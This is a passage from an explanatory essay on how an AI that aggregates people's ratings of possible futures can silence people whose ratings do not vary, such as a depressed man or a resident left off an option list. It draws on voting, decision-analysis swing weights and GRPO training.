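Today's models may be more likely to make the opposite mistake, because they tend to understate differences between people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) warns that simulating particular people risks "smoothing out individual voices". If a model of Ben halved the gap between his ratings, from 0.3 to 0.15, it would also halve his influence. People with unusual preferences would probably lose the most influence, and they could not easily find out.

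### People who lose their say

Cal may have rated both plans 0.1 because he dislikes them equally for good reasons, because he has given up expecting anything from planners, or because he is so depressed that no future seems worth having. Someone who is content with anything and rates both plans 0.9 has no influence either.

In some of these cases, the choice greatly affects the person's well-being. Suppose option B includes a clinic that would treat Cal's depression. An index of his sleep, health and ability to work would be 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B. If the AI used this index for Cal and self-ratings for the other two people, B would win by 1.7 to 1.4. If it uses Cal's own ratings instead, A wins and he gets no treatment.

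Rescaling can't increase Cal's influence because his ratings never vary, and a gap of zero stays zero whatever the AI multiplies it by. Stretching the scale did increase Devi's influence because, although she had learned to expect little, she still rated the future with a village pump slightly higher.

Equation 7.7, the formula Hibbard gave up, might have helped, because Cal might rate B at 0.8 after treatment. Switching to present-day ratings stops an AI from drugging people into contentment, but it also stops the AI from counting a recovery that the patient can't yet imagine. With regular relearning, the AI would learn Cal's new outlook once he was better, but only if something other than his own ratings had led it to build the clinic.

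Limits on harm have the same gap if they rely on people's own preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a rule that nobody may end up worse off, by their own preferences, than if the AI had chosen at random. To follow it, the AI gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below that level. In data from 2,387 people who compared AI models' answers, the usual methods left some people worse off than random choice, and this rule prevented it. But the rule would never protect Cal, because a person who rates everything the same is, by their own ratings, exactly as well off as under random choice, whatever the AI does.

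If a person with severe depression gives ratings that never vary, his friends' ratings might still reflect his well-being, provided he has friends. Designers could also let guardians answer for people like him, as Hibbard does for young children, but somebody would have to decide whom this covers. Uniform ratings alone would be a bad test, because a contented monk would give them too, but they would be a good reason to talk to the person. Medical records could then help to distinguish a monk who is well from a patient who has stopped eating.

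### What would Cal's death cost?

Hibbard's rule that dead people score 0, which the 2012 paper lacked, protects Cal less than it seems to. The formula in his book gives a 0 only to people who are dead at the time from which the AI takes their values. An AI planning from the present uses people's current values, and everyone on the list is currently alive. So a future in which Cal dies gets whatever rating he would give it now. If he is so depressed that he rates that future at 0.1 too, his death does not lower the calculated score.

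Designers could close this gap by scoring a person as 0 in every future in which the AI kills them or lets them die early. Cal's ratings would then vary, giving him a little influence. His death would lower the total by 0.1, compared with 0.9 for someone who rates everything at 0.9. If both needed an ambulance and the AI had only one, it would send it to the other person. The AI would also adopt a plan that raised Ann's rating by 0.15 and led to Cal's death.

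The curve gives Cal more protection. With the steep version, his rating of 0.1 counts as 0.40, which is more than Ann could gain by going from 0.4 to 1. But a person who rates everything at 0 would still have no protection. A safer design would forbid the AI to trade lives for satisfaction, whatever anyone's ratings were.

Objective measures aren't always better. Quality-adjusted life years also give less weight to a year saved for a sick person than to a year saved for a healthy one. Counting unadjusted years would treat the two equally.

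### Who draws up the list?

Whether someone's ratings vary also depends on what they are rating. Suppose a town is choosing between two sites for a waste plant, both on Nora's street. She rates each at 0.1, so only the ratings of her neighbours, Omar and Tess, affect which site is chosen. If somebody then suggests a disused quarry and Nora rates it higher, her ratings vary and can influence the decision.

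| | North end of the street | South end of the street | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Omar | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Tess | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Nora had a preference about the plant all along, but the planners left out the only option on which she could express it, and so left out the best site. This removed her influence without changing anyone's ratings.

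A voting rule can't fix this by itself. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, study a rule that compares options in pairs by how many people prefer each one, and that can choose a mixture of options. In their example, 100 delegates choose between four national budgets, and the rule picks a blend of three. Withdrawing the fourth budget doesn't change the result. That protects the delegates against someone who adds or removes a losing proposal, but not against someone who keeps the best one off the list. Brandl and Brandt set aside the question of where the proposals come from.

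In theory, Hibbard's AI considers every future its actions might lead to, so nobody draws up a list of options. In practice it could consider only a sample, and its designers would choose how to draw the sample and which actions to include. Residents could reduce the designers' power by proposing options of their own. An AI could also search for options that people with uniform ratings would rate differently from the others. In Nora's case, that search would have found the quarry.

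Designers must also decide how to count skipped questions, since people who skip a question aren't necessarily indifferent. In the French experiment, a blank counted as 0, which was the lowest mark on the scale from 0 to 2 but the middle mark on the scale from −1 to 1. Measured from the bottom of each scale, the last-placed candidate's score was 13 per cent of the winner's on the first scale and 45 per cent on the second. Baujard and colleagues attribute part of the difference to blanks and part to voters' reluctance to give negative marks.

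### The same arithmetic within one person

Something similar happens when one person weighs several values. Suppose Ann is choosing a flat and cares most about safety. If all the flats are equally safe, safety adds the same amount to each one's score and has no effect on her choice. She may decide by the view from the kitchen. An observer who inferred her values from that choice would conclude that she cares about views and not about safety.

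Decision analysts, who help people to make such choices systematically, therefore distinguish how important something is in general from how much it matters to the decision. Suppose Ann has two flats to choose from:

| | Rent per month | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | £900 | 75 minutes |
| Flat 2 | £910 | 15 minutes |

Ann says that rent matters more to her than travel, and gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the better flat on each measure scores 1 and the worse one scores 0, flat 1 gets a total of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. By choosing flat 1, Ann would save £10 a month but spend two more hours a day travelling.

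Swing weights prevent this mistake. The analyst asks Ann to imagine a flat with the worst value of each feature, at £910 a month and 75 minutes from work, and to say which feature she would improve first. She chooses the journey, which gets 100 points, and gives a £10 cut in rent only 5. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.95 for the journey and 0.05 for the rent, so flat 2 wins. If both flats had the same rent, rent would get no points and a weight of 0, however short of money she was.

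People find it hard, without help, to adjust the weight they give a feature to how much the options differ on it. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people who were asked how important each feature was did not adjust their weights properly when the range of options changed. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that people took more account of the range when they made explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance directly.

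An AI that asked people how important health and income were, and used the answers as fixed weights, could make the same mistake as Ann. Hibbard's method has an advantage because people rate whole futures without stating any weights. But his AI still has to learn from cases in which the important things vary. If everyone it observes has always had clean water, it will have little evidence of how much they would mind losing it, and it might underrate the danger of a plan that put the supply at risk.

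The same arithmetic applies when developers train language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, even if they are all wrong. The method also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, so a pair of answers that score 0.50 and 0.52 affects the model as strongly as a pair that score 0 and 1. *DAPO* (2025) describes a version that skips questions on which the answers are all right or all wrong, and replaces them with questions on which the results differ.
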